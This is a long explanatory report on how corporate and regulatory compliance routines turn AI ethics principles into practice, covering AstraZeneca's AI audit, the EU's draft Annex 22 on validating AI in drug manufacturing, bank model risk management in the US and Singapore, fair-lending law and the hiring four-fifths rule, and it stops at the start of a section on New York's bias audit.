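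The company also had procedures for quality, data management, product safety and sustainability, and its business areas ran largely independently. Management decided against a single new AI procedure and let each business area work out its own arrangements, as long as they agreed with the published principles. Head office provided a compliance document that broke each principle into more concrete commitments, and an online playbook on developing, testing and using AI. It also set up an advisory service for staff and a board to review high-risk uses, and it commissioned the audit.

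The compliance document was the first step of translation, and it made some principles more concrete than others. "Fair" became a commitment to try to use robust, inclusive datasets, which an auditor can ask about, and a commitment to treat people and communities fairly, which restates the principle. "Accountable" became governance in proportion to each system's impact and risk, an idea familiar to anyone who had worked on a risk review. The document also included respect for human dignity and autonomy, but gave no test for it.

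Mökander and colleagues explain in a later paper that the company interpreted transparency procedurally, requiring business areas to be open about their use of AI and about its strengths and limits. A manager can tell whether a team has met this duty, but it is narrower than what a patient might take transparency to mean, because a team can disclose that it uses a model without being able to explain any particular result. The compliance document also included a promise of explainable decisions.

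### Deciding what counts as AI

The company then had to decide which systems the principles covered. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians worried that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. One manager objected, "We are not doing any AI projects," and said the work was only large-scale analysis with standard statistical techniques.

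AstraZeneca stopped looking for a precise definition of what its AI rules cover and listed examples instead. The rules cover an automated test that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial, because its result affects people, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis. Staff then class each system as low, medium or high risk, based on the harm it could do to people or the company and how much it decides without human judgement.

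This solution was sensible and probably covered more of what matters than a technical definition would have. But it made an inventory of the company's AI systems hard to compile. Technology companies had also found that they needed an inventory before they could review anything. Without one, the auditors depended on the business areas to choose the projects for detailed review. The audit had no good way to find an awkward project if a business area hid it, though Mökander and Floridi don't report that anyone did.

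Departments also understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom work with patients or their data, thought of harm to patients, while sales and marketing staff thought of money and contracts. One interviewee often had to remind colleagues from data protection that AI ethics covered more than privacy breaches. Staff in one department could therefore record a concern on the risk form that staff in another would leave out.

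### A 14-week audit with no model tests

A large professional services firm, which the researchers agreed not to name, carried out the audit in the last quarter of 2021. It examined how the company governed AI overall and then looked closely at selected projects. The auditors interviewed managers and developers and read their documentation. They did not review source code or datasets, or test model outputs.

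Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, according to *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*. About four full-time staff had also worked on AI governance through 2020 and 2021.

The auditors asked open questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair, instead of using yes-or-no checklists. Mökander and Floridi thought the most useful moments came when company experts and auditors argued about how to measure a particular model. But some staff were puzzled. One participant said the meetings dealt only with basic assumptions and the completeness of documents, and added, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

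The year of observation revealed several weaknesses. Parts of the company still didn't know about the compliance document when the audit took place. The requirement for inclusive datasets worked only for models that AstraZeneca had trained itself, because neither the company nor the auditors could fully see how suppliers had trained theirs. Asked about one system's training data, a participant replied, "I don't know to be honest," and said attempts to get it from the outside partner had failed. If a company checks its own models more strictly than bought-in ones, managers have a reason to send their riskiest projects to suppliers. Mökander and Floridi recommend adding ethical criteria to companies' existing purchasing procedures.

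### What changed at AstraZeneca

The case led to a second paper. *Challenges and best practices in corporate AI governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) advises managers at other companies to build on existing policies and structures, use practical language, manage risk in purchasing as well as development, and keep training their staff. Three of the five authors were AstraZeneca employees who had helped run the programme. An AstraZeneca studentship, administered by the university, funded Mökander's doctoral research at Oxford.

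They argue for using existing structures because employees already receive a stream of governance initiatives and will see a duplicate procedure as unnecessary. If a company instead updates a step its developers already follow, they can see what they have to do differently. By using a familiar term such as "risk assessment", the company can bring AI into its quality system without a debate about what AI is. This is a better case for translation than the one the Debevoise lawyers drew from the history of money-laundering rules, because these authors had tried it in a large company without a statute requiring it.

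The demonstrable outcomes were mostly organisational. The approaching audit prompted managers to discuss the principles with their teams, and business areas set up procedures to show that they followed the principles. One employee said that working with the AI ethics team had raised new points to consider when developing a system. Another had to remind colleagues that the aim was to do the right thing, because preparing for the audit was taking up so much of their attention.

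Neither paper names an AI system that anyone altered, delayed or stopped because of the principles, or describes a decision by the board for high-risk uses. Mökander and Floridi deliberately studied only the difficulties of carrying out an audit, not its effects on AI systems. Such changes may have happened and gone unpublished because of trade secrets. But the employees who ran the programme had good reason to mention any model it had improved, so there is little evidence that it changed AI systems.

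The claim that integration works better than a separate structure has a similar problem. The study covered only one company, with no company that used a separate structure for comparison. The claim fits the experience of the data scientist with the rejected bias checklists, but people can also accept a procedure easily because it demands little of them.

They also argue that companies have a financial incentive, since fixing a software bug during testing can cost up to 15 times as much as fixing it during design. This incentive applies to faults the company would eventually have to fix. It doesn't apply to harms that fall on other people, such as when a recruitment model seldom suggests older people for a clinical trial that can go ahead without them.

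Mökander and colleagues acknowledge that they have no good answer to the problem of measurement. Fairness and transparency are hard to quantify, and counting procedures encourages box-ticking. They conclude that indicators should mainly serve to start discussions that inform design. That may be the best use of a fairness score in a project meeting, but it leaves management unable to tell whether the programme is failing. Outsiders would have learned more from even a crude count of the projects that the high-risk board had changed or refused than they did from the 2,000 hours.

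### From ethics principles to good practice for evidence

AstraZeneca wrote its own principles, but the industry's global trade body, the International Federation of Pharmaceutical Manufacturers and Associations (IFPMA), has also published a set. Its *Artificial intelligence (“AI”) ethics principles*, released in July 2022, are guidance that member companies should consider and adapt. In January 2026 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA jointly issued ten principles, the *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*. These cover AI that companies use to produce or analyse evidence about a medicine, from laboratory work to manufacturing and the monitoring of side effects.

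The differences reflect what each body considered its responsibility, since the regulators did not set out to revise the industry's text. They still fairly illustrate what happens to ethical concerns when people whose job is to judge evidence write the list of principles.

| Concern | IFPMA, 2022 | EMA and FDA, 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dignity and rights | AI should respect the rights and dignity of all people | AI should align with ethical and human-centric values | Narrowed |
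| Patients' control of their healthcare | Companies should support it where applicable | None | Dropped |
| Bias | Companies should check data and design assumptions for bias and keep correcting it | Data should be fit for use and models should generalise | Narrowed |
| Diversity among developers | Companies should seek it | Teams need expertise from several disciplines | Dropped |
| Human control | AI should not have complete autonomy where it could directly and significantly affect people | Oversight should match the risk, and companies should test people and AI together | Narrowed, with a test added |
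| Accountability | Companies answer for their AI, including suppliers' systems | No principle of its own | Dropped |
| Privacy | Companies should build it into the design | Companies should protect sensitive data throughout | Kept |
| Openness | Companies should publicly describe how they use AI | Users and patients should get plain-language information, including on performance and updates | Narrowed in audience, with detail added |
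| Traceable records | None | Companies should document data sources, processing and analysis so that others can verify them | Added |

The words "fairness", "bias", "dignity" and "accountability" do not appear in the regulators' text. Accountability is probably the least serious omission, because medicines law already makes companies responsible. At a meeting with industry in February 2026, regulators repeated that the companies that run trials and apply for approval are ultimately responsible (EMA, 2026).

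The omission of bias matters more. A dose-prediction model may generalise well to patients like those in the trial, and a reviewer could reasonably call its data fit for use. But if the trial included few pregnant women or people with kidney disease, someone has to check separately how the model performs for them. A careful reviewer would, and the principle on generalising gives a basis for doing so. However, the ten principles contain no instruction to look for unequal results, whereas the IFPMA text contains one for companies.

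In return, the regulators' version is much easier to inspect. An inspector can check whether a company can trace where a dataset came from and whether it has scheduled a re-evaluation. Neither text is binding yet. The law firm McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* describes the ten principles as less than formal guidance but a signal of what will follow. European regulators aim to complete guidance on AI in clinical development in 2027 and to consult that spring on a Q&A about side-effect monitoring, according to EMA (2026). The proposed EU Biotech Act would also require EMA to write AI guidance.

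These documents will matter a great deal because the EU AI Act will have a limited role. Simmons & Simmons' *EMA and FDA publish 10 Key Guiding Principles for Good AI practice* (2026) explains that most uses of AI in developing and making medicines fall outside the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. If the medicines regulators leave out a concern, drug companies may therefore have no legal duty to address it, except under general laws such as the GDPR.

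### Validating a model like a machine

Manufacturing has gone furthest in turning broad principles into tests. Companies that make medicines for the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and Annex 11 of the EU's GMP guidelines covers computer systems. A manufacturer must validate such a system by documenting evidence that it does its job under defined conditions. The manufacturer then controls every change so that the evidence still applies to the system in use.

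In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an international network of medicines inspectorates, published a six-page draft that extends this approach to AI. *Annex 22* applies to models that are trained on data and have critical uses, meaning uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

Suppose a factory wants to use a camera and an AI model to inspect filled vials and reject cracked ones. Before any testing, an expert in the process describes the task and all the vials the system might inspect, including rare kinds. The expert divides the vials into subgroups where that makes sense, for example by production line or type of defect, and sets the scores the model must reach.

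The expert can't set those scores below what the factory's existing inspection already achieves. If human inspectors catch 92% of cracked vials, the model has to catch at least 92%. But Drapeau points out in the trade journal article *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (2026) that most companies have never measured the error rate of the people they want to replace.

The test vials must represent everything the model will be used on, and each subgroup must contain enough of them for a statistically reliable result. Specialists check that the labels are right. The people who train the model must never have had access to the test data. If the factory cannot keep them separate from the staff who have had access, anyone who might have seen the test data may work on the training only alongside a colleague who has not.

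During the test, the system records which features led to each decision, perhaps as a heat map on the photograph, and a reviewer checks that those features are relevant. A model that rejects vials because of a reflection on the glass would fail this review even if it scored well. If the model's confidence in a result is low, the company should consider having it report "undecided".

After release, the company monitors the model's performance and the images the model receives. A new lamp above the production line counts as a change, so the company must either retest the model or justify not retesting it.

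Several AI principles are recognisable in Annex 22. Explainability has become a record of features with a named use, and human oversight appears in the expert's approval. The subgroup rule would also have caught the gap in the skin-cancer app, but the subgroups in Annex 22 are sites, machines, materials and defects. The annex includes the statistical method that fairness advocates want from AI developers, but uses it to protect the quality of products such as vials.

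In a factory this substitution is mostly reasonable, since a cracked vial is dangerous to whoever receives it. It would do more damage in clinical development, where the relevant subgroups are groups of people.

The draft also covers the problem that AstraZeneca's auditors ran into with suppliers. Under the draft, a manufacturer must have and review the documentation for a critical model, even if an outside company trained and tested it. A manager who answered "I don't know" about the test data could not use the model for a critical task.

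### The reviewer as part of the process

Like the guidance on overtrust in medical devices, the draft annex treats human oversight as something the company must control. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision, it must describe the operator's responsibility and monitor their training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to check every output.

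Sachin Bhandari, a compliance consultant, gives a good reason for this in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. One of his clients used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of deviations, and the quality team approved each rating. Each rating looked plausible, but a periodic review showed that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low, including some that should have been high risk. Its training data came from a factory that made sterile products, while this site did packaging, and it gave low scores to reports that lacked words such as "sterile". The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

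This is a small, clear case of a quality routine making a substantive difference. The periodic review found a fault that a person approving one output at a time could not see, and the company changed how it used the tool. The account comes from a consultant describing his own work without naming the client, so nobody else can check it.

In the United States, the FDA already enforces existing quality rules when drug companies use AI. In April 2026 it sent a warning letter to a small Michigan company that made homeopathic products. According to the letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and production records, and had not reviewed them properly. It had also sold products without validating its manufacturing process. The owner told inspectors that the AI agent had never mentioned this requirement. Hubmayr's *What You’re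 Not Told by AI—and the Consequences*, published by the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE), calls it the first FDA warning letter to cite inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing.

The FDA applied a long-standing regulation that makes a firm's quality unit responsible for approving procedures and specifications, so the agency needed no AI principle. If the company resumes production, an authorised person from that unit must clear anything an AI agent produces. The firm had already stopped making drugs, but inspectors had also found insects, filth and untested ingredients, so the halt can't be attributed to the AI violation.

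### The exclusion of generative AI

The draft Annex 22 allows a model in critical uses only if it is static, meaning it doesn't keep learning after the test, and deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. The draft therefore states that generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical tasks in manufacturing. Companies may use them for other work if qualified people check that the output is suitable.

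This power to keep a whole class of AI out of certain decisions is rare in compliance routines, and no common AI principle includes it. The exclusion stems from validation and has little to do with ethics. Validation assumes that the system in use is the same one that passed the test, and a model that changes or varies its answers weakens that assumption.

Varying answers may be the smaller part of the difficulty. Drapeau, who expects the exclusion to soften, lists four of the draft's controls that language models struggle to meet:

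- A manufacturer can't show that its test cases were absent from the training data, because it didn't assemble that data and can't inspect it.
- A model's explanation of its answer is further generated text, which may not reflect how it reached the answer.
- A model can assign a high probability to a false statement, so a confidence threshold may not catch it.
- The supplier may update the model without the manufacturer noticing.

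Making a language model's output repeatable would solve none of these problems. Drapeau thinks validating the model alone is the wrong aim. Drug makers have always relied on people, who also vary from day to day, and they manage that variation by training staff, defining their tasks and checking their work. On this view, a company should test a particular person using a particular version of a system for a defined task, and test again when the person, version or task changes.

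Comparing AI models with people is useful but has a limit, as Drapeau partly concedes. Someone reviewing a finished report can't see how the model produced it, and people tend to trust confident text. Companies also know when they replace an employee, but they may not know when a supplier replaces a model. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 proposes a seven-step assessment of whether a model is credible for one defined use.

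The consultation on Annex 22 ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations*, a prominent theme was that the annex should base its rules on the risk and controls of each use instead of banning particular technologies outright. Industry associations repeated this at the February meeting with regulators, where they asked that generative AI be allowed in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework.

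EMA responded with an expert workshop. According to the event's web page, *Good manufacturing practice*, the drafting group wanted evidence on guardrails, meaning technical and procedural limits on what a model can do. EMA also asked whether there were critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough.

The first day, 30 June 2026, was open to outside experts. Academics were among those invited, but EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) assigns all six topics to speakers from industry or professional associations. Three speakers from EFPIA, the European drug industry federation, each led a topic, including the one on the limits of risk-based controls. Speakers from the Parenteral Drug Association and ISPE led the rest, and patients had no topic of their own. The drafting group met alone on the second day, so the regulators kept the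 decision, but most of the prepared argument they had heard came from associations whose members want to use the technology.

The workshop did not change the draft of Annex 22. EMA's inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, but in early November the annex was still a consultation draft that excluded generative AI. If the final version replaces the exclusion with guardrails, the clauses on human review will matter much more. Manufacturers would then have to show that their reviewers reliably catch a model's mistakes, and in Bhandari's experience, most teams have far more practice testing software than testing reviewers.

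## Banks: AI principles inside model risk management

Banks used statistics to decide who got a loan decades before anyone published AI principles, and some have lost a lot of money because their models were wrong. Their compliance routine is model risk management, in which they list their mathematical models, check them independently and limit their use. It resembles drug makers' validation within quality management, except that banks also employ people to challenge a model's developers.

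### The 2011 guidance and effective challenge

For 15 years the main American text on model risk management was SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It covered almost any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn data into an estimate. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor of compliance templates, insurers and financial technology firms adopted it too, because it was the most concrete document available.

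Suppose a bank wants a machine-learning model to decide credit card applications. The bank lists the model in an inventory, along with its purpose, owner and any limits on its use. The developers document which data they used and why they chose the method. A validator who did not help build the model and has no stake in its use then examines the work.

The validator first checks conceptual soundness, or whether the data and design suit the model's purpose. The validator then compares predictions with results. If the model gave 1,000 customers a 4% chance of default, about 40 should have defaulted. The bank also has to keep monitoring the model after launch, because a model built in good years may fail in a recession.

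The agencies wanted an attitude they called "effective challenge", which they thought depended on incentives, competence and influence. Validators should gain nothing from approving a model, know enough to find its faults, and have enough standing that the bank acts on what they find. The guidance also gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use, which reviewers at technology companies often lacked.

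Two common AI principles gain a lot from this routine. Accountability becomes a named owner, and reliability becomes independent testing. Fairness gains much less, because the agencies described the consequences of model risk as financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. An applicant whom the model wrongly refuses therefore counts mainly as lost business or a possible scandal. American banks did test lending models for discrimination, but because of a separate body of law.

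### How well the challenge works

In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, a trading unit of JPMorgan Chase began using a new model to estimate how much it could lose in a day. The estimate fell by about half overnight. The bank's independent Model Review Group had approved the change. A year later, the bank's own task force reported that the traders' side had pressed for quick approval, which may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook flaws. The group was therefore formally independent but had too little influence. Staff also ran the model in spreadsheets they filled in by hand, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year.

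Supervisors can supply some of that influence. Between 2016 and 2021 the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest eurozone banks, reviewed the models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. It carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and found more than 5,800 deficiencies. Capital requirements depend on a bank's risk-weighted assets, and the ECB's decisions raised the risk-weighted assets covered by these models by about 12%, or €275 billion.

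This is one of the clearest examples of a compliance routine having a real effect, because the banks had to hold more capital or reduce their risks. It also reflects poorly on internal validation, since EU law already required these banks to validate the models. But the review concerned the safety of banks, and nobody has published a comparable count of lending models that validators restricted or stopped because of how the models treated applicants.

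### The 2026 guidance and generative AI

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the core method, still emphasising effective independent challenge, clear accountability and oversight of suppliers. But the new definition of a model, in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), covers only complex quantitative methods and leaves out simple arithmetic and rule-based software. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

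The new guidance also has less force than the 2011 text. Neither is law, but examiners could criticise a bank for falling short of the 2011 text, whereas non-compliance with the new one "will not result in supervisory criticism". Examiners can still use their general power to act against unsafe banking, including a bank's use of dangerous models. But a validator who wants to delay a profitable launch can no longer warn that examiners will object to a breach of the guidance. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to drop other recent policies that raise the bar for criticising banks, because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI.

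The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider them novel and rapidly evolving. An American bank may therefore use a language model for critical decisions without the guidance applying, whereas the exclusion in Europe's draft Annex 22 is meant to keep drug makers from using one for critical decisions. For example, the guidance covers an ordinary machine-learning model that scores loan applications, but not a language model that reads the applications and recommends a decision.

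Two commentators in the trade newspaper American Banker see less of a gap. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks still have to face the risks even if regulators find definitive guidance impractical. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, thinks examiners have some of the tools they need. Both are right about the general duties, but those duties existed before 2011, and supervisors still thought banks needed more specific guidance.

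In November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these systems. The framework uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, following an executive order of October 2026. The OCC (2026) lists sixteen areas examiners may look at, including human control, testing, privacy and independent challenge, and ties the strength of controls to what could go wrong. A simple agent that can start payments may need more control than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. AstraZeneca's risk levels work in much the same way.

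But the document is a resource for examiners and creates no new expectations for banks (Newsroom America, 2026). None of the sixteen areas is named for fairness, so an examiner would have to raise it under compliance. The agencies plan to ask the public how banks should manage AI models, so the position may change again.

Validators need to understand an AI model to challenge it effectively, which is difficult under any rules if the supplier won't explain how it was trained. In a 2024 survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, mainly because they had bought it from somebody else.

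### Singapore, from four values to a supervisor's expectations

Singapore offers an unusually complete example of translation because one regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has been involved from the first principles to the final guidelines. MAS is both the central bank and the financial supervisor. In 2018 it issued 14 principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency, known as FEAT, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*. The principles were voluntary.

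In 2019 MAS started Veritas, a project in which banks, insurers and technology firms worked out how to assess an AI system against FEAT. In early 2021 the project published its first results, a method for testing fairness and worked examples on credit scoring and marketing. Methods for ethics, accountability and transparency followed in 2022.

Under the fairness method, a firm first identifies the system's purpose and the people it could disadvantage. It then checks its data and model for unintended bias, measures the disadvantage, justifies any personal attributes it uses, and sets up monitoring. For example, a lender might refuse loans to 10% of the men who would have repaid and 15% of the women who would have repaid. It has to state which kind of unfairness it is trying to avoid, calculate the gap, and estimate how much accuracy or profit it would lose by narrowing it. If it keeps the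 gap, it has to write down why.

| Value | What FEAT asks for | What Veritas made testable | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | AI should not systematically disadvantage people unless the firm can justify it | The gap between groups, on a measure the firm chooses | How large a gap is too large |
| Ethics | AI decisions should meet at least the standards for human ones | Whether staff have compared the system with the firm's own values | Whether those values are good enough |
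| Accountability | Firms answer for models they buy in, and customers can appeal | Who approved the system, and whether an appeal channel exists | Whether appeals succeed |
| Transparency | Customers can ask which data affected a decision, and how | Whether the firm can produce an explanation | Whether the customer can use it |

Fairness gained the most, because it became a calculation with a written justification. FEAT allowed a disadvantage that a firm could justify, and this loophole remains in Veritas, which sets no fixed limit comparable to the impact ratio in American hiring law. A firm can therefore measure a large gap, explain it and carry on. Ethics gained the least, since a firm answering a checklist about its own values will seldom give an answer it dislikes.

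MAS then moved towards supervision, reviewing AI model risk management at selected banks in mid-2024. That December it published the good practices it had found, such as AI inventories and independent validation of the riskier models. The paper is useful to other banks but doesn't show how common these practices are. Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) describes a handbook on managing AI risk that a consortium of 24 firms produced in March 2026.

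On 7 October 2026 MAS issued the final Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, so they cover the systems that the American guidance leaves out. The main expectations are clear accountability for oversight, control of risks throughout a system's life, control of supplier risks, and effort in proportion to the risk (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026).

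Most of what FEAT lists under accountability reappears in the MAS guidelines, which move responsibility up to the board and senior management. None of the main expectations concerns a customer's right to an explanation or an appeal. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore* says MAS meant the draft guidelines to complement FEAT, not replace it, so FEAT's promises of explanation and appeal still stand, but they are voluntary.

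Firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk management systems from October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) explains that the draft had placed fairness among the life cycle controls. A Singapore bank may therefore go ten years from the first fairness principle before its supervisor expects a fairness control. This order is defensible, since a bank can't control models it hasn't listed. Firms aren't fined for breaching MAS guidelines alone, but how well a firm follows them can affect the supervisor's view of it.

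### The reasons for refusing a loan

Explainability is the AI principle with the oldest legal equivalent in banking. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give its main reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, normally within 30 days. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific, so a lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low.

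The official commentary on the regulation describes how a lender using a scoring system can find the reasons. The lender may compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The invented applicant below scored 300 points against a pass mark of 380.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
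|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 40 | 95 | 55 | 60 | 20 |
| Length of credit history | 50 | 80 | 30 | 85 | 35 |
| Late payments | 110 | 120 | 10 | 125 | 15 |
| Income | 100 | 90 | None | 80 | None |

The main reason for the denial is card balances if the lender compares the applicant with people who just passed, or the short credit history if it compares the applicant with everyone. The commentary permits both methods. The lender's choice affects what the applicant will try to do, because the applicant can pay down a balance this month but can't make a credit history longer.

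Machine-learning models make it harder to explain why a loan was refused, because the effect of one factor depends on the others. A high balance might matter only for people with short credit histories. Lenders therefore use methods such as Shapley values, which average a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. In 2022, researchers from Stanford and the non-profit research centre FinRegLab tested explanation tools from seven technology companies on lending models. Some reliably identified the factors behind a refusal, but none was best on every test, and the results depended on how people used the tools.

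The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender isn't excused from giving reasons for a refusal because its model is too complex to explain. In January 2025 it reported that its examiners had found lenders using models with more than a thousand input variables, and had told them to test whether the reasons in their notices were accurate. The notice requirement can therefore constrain the model itself, as few transparency principles do, because a lender that can't extract accurate reasons from a model can't lawfully use it to refuse people.

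The applicant still learns little from the refusal notice. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the person, and may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short. The notice doesn't include the pass mark for each factor, whether a smaller loan would have been approved, or the fact that the model makes more mistakes about people with few past loans. If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the applicant can get a free copy and dispute errors in it, but American law gives no general right to have a person reconsider the decision.

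### Disparate impact in US lending law

The reasons a lender gives for refusing one applicant can't show whether it treats groups differently. To judge that, American regulators long used disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group. A lender could defend the rule by showing that it served a legitimate business need, unless another rule would meet that need with less harm.

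Disparate impact doctrine gave banks a reason to compare models. For example, a lender might have one model that approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, and another that approves 59% and 50% with almost the same default rate. A validator interested only in accuracy would keep the first, but the doctrine required the lender to explain why it didn't use the second.

The CFPB's January 2025 report describes examiners applying the doctrine to credit card lenders whose scoring models produced worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants. By testing alternatives, the examiners found models that appeared to reduce the gaps while predicting about as well. In an earlier private review of Upstart, an online lending platform that uses AI, a law firm acting as independent monitor found a substantial approval gap for Black applicants and a possible alternative model. Upstart objected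 that the alternative was less accurate, and the monitorship closed in 2024 without agreement on how much accuracy a lender should give up.

The test can also clear a lender. After customers complained in 2019 that the Apple Card gave women lower credit limits than their husbands, New York's financial regulator analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants and found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised the bank's customer service and transparency.

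Federal regulators have abandoned the disparate impact doctrine. President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate it in April 2025, and on 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not allow disparate impact claims. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The rule took effect on 21 July. By then, the bureau had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and was looking only for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

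The remaining federal test depends on intent, so it will seldom catch a discriminatory machine-learning model. The model has no intentions, and its developers rarely write down a wish to discriminate. The April guidance on model risk had also withdrawn the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, including an appendix on compliance. These changes do not stop banks from comparing models for fairness, but federal examiners no longer ask them to.

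The CFPB may lose in court over its rule removing the "effects test", which had been in the regulation since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents plaintiffs in the dispute, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the bureau has set aside 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, judges and regulators. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit against the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes it down, so a lender that stops testing now takes little risk under that statute.

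A lender that doesn't test its models for disparate impact still risks claims under the Fair Housing Act and some state laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate impact claims. Leung (2026) lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose own laws still allow them. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company, over an underwriting model that had used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The state alleged that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest agreed to test its models for unfair results, as a fairness principle would require.

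### Questions that validators don't ask

Validators judge whether a model does its job, and they are good at noticing when it doesn't, but someone else usually decides whether that job is good for customers. For example, a card company could build a model to find people who will carry a balance for years and pay a lot of interest. The model should pass validation if it finds them accurately and the data are sound.

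There is evidence that lenders do look for such customers. Hong Ru and Antoinette Schoar studied credit card offers sent to American households and found that less-educated people got more offers with low introductory rates and high late fees. They studied the offers, not the models behind them, but a better model would make this kind of targeting more precise.

Better prediction also doesn't help everyone equally. *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), by Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, compared older statistical methods with machine learning on millions of US mortgages. Machine learning predicted default better overall, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the switch. A validator who checks only whether the new model predicts better than the old one would approve it.

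Some of the unfairness comes from the data rather than the model. In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Blattner and Nelson found that American credit scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would cut the gaps in mortgage approval by about half. A validator can record thin files as a limitation of the model, but fixing them would take different data, such as rent payments, and the bank's managers and the credit bureaus decide whether to collect it.

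Britain handles the question about customers through a different compliance routine. Since July 2023, the Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to check whether their products offer fair value. A British bank using the card model above would have to justify the card itself as well as the model's predictions.

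## Hiring: fairness measured with a ratio from employment law

American employers, like lenders, had to consider disparate impact long before they bought AI. The Supreme Court established the doctrine in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about job requirements that kept out many Black workers. Federal agencies needed a quick way to spot such requirements, and in 1978 they adopted the four-fifths rule. In 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, and it based the audits on the same calculation.

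### The four-fifths rule

A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who pass a stage of hiring. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose a company's software screens CVs and passes 300 of 500 men and 180 of 400 women. The selection rates are 60% and 45%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. The company could have reached 0.8 by passing 12 more women or by passing 19 fewer men, though the second change would not have helped any woman.

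The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law at work, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio starts an inquiry, in which the employer can defend its test much as a lender could defend a lending rule. If the software had passed 12 of 20 men and 9 of 20 women, the ratio would again be 0.75, but with so few applicants, chance could easily explain the difference.

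The rule can also miss large differences in rejection rates because it compares pass rates. A tool that passes 98% of men and 92% of women has a ratio of 0.94, although it rejects women four times as often.

### New York's bias audit

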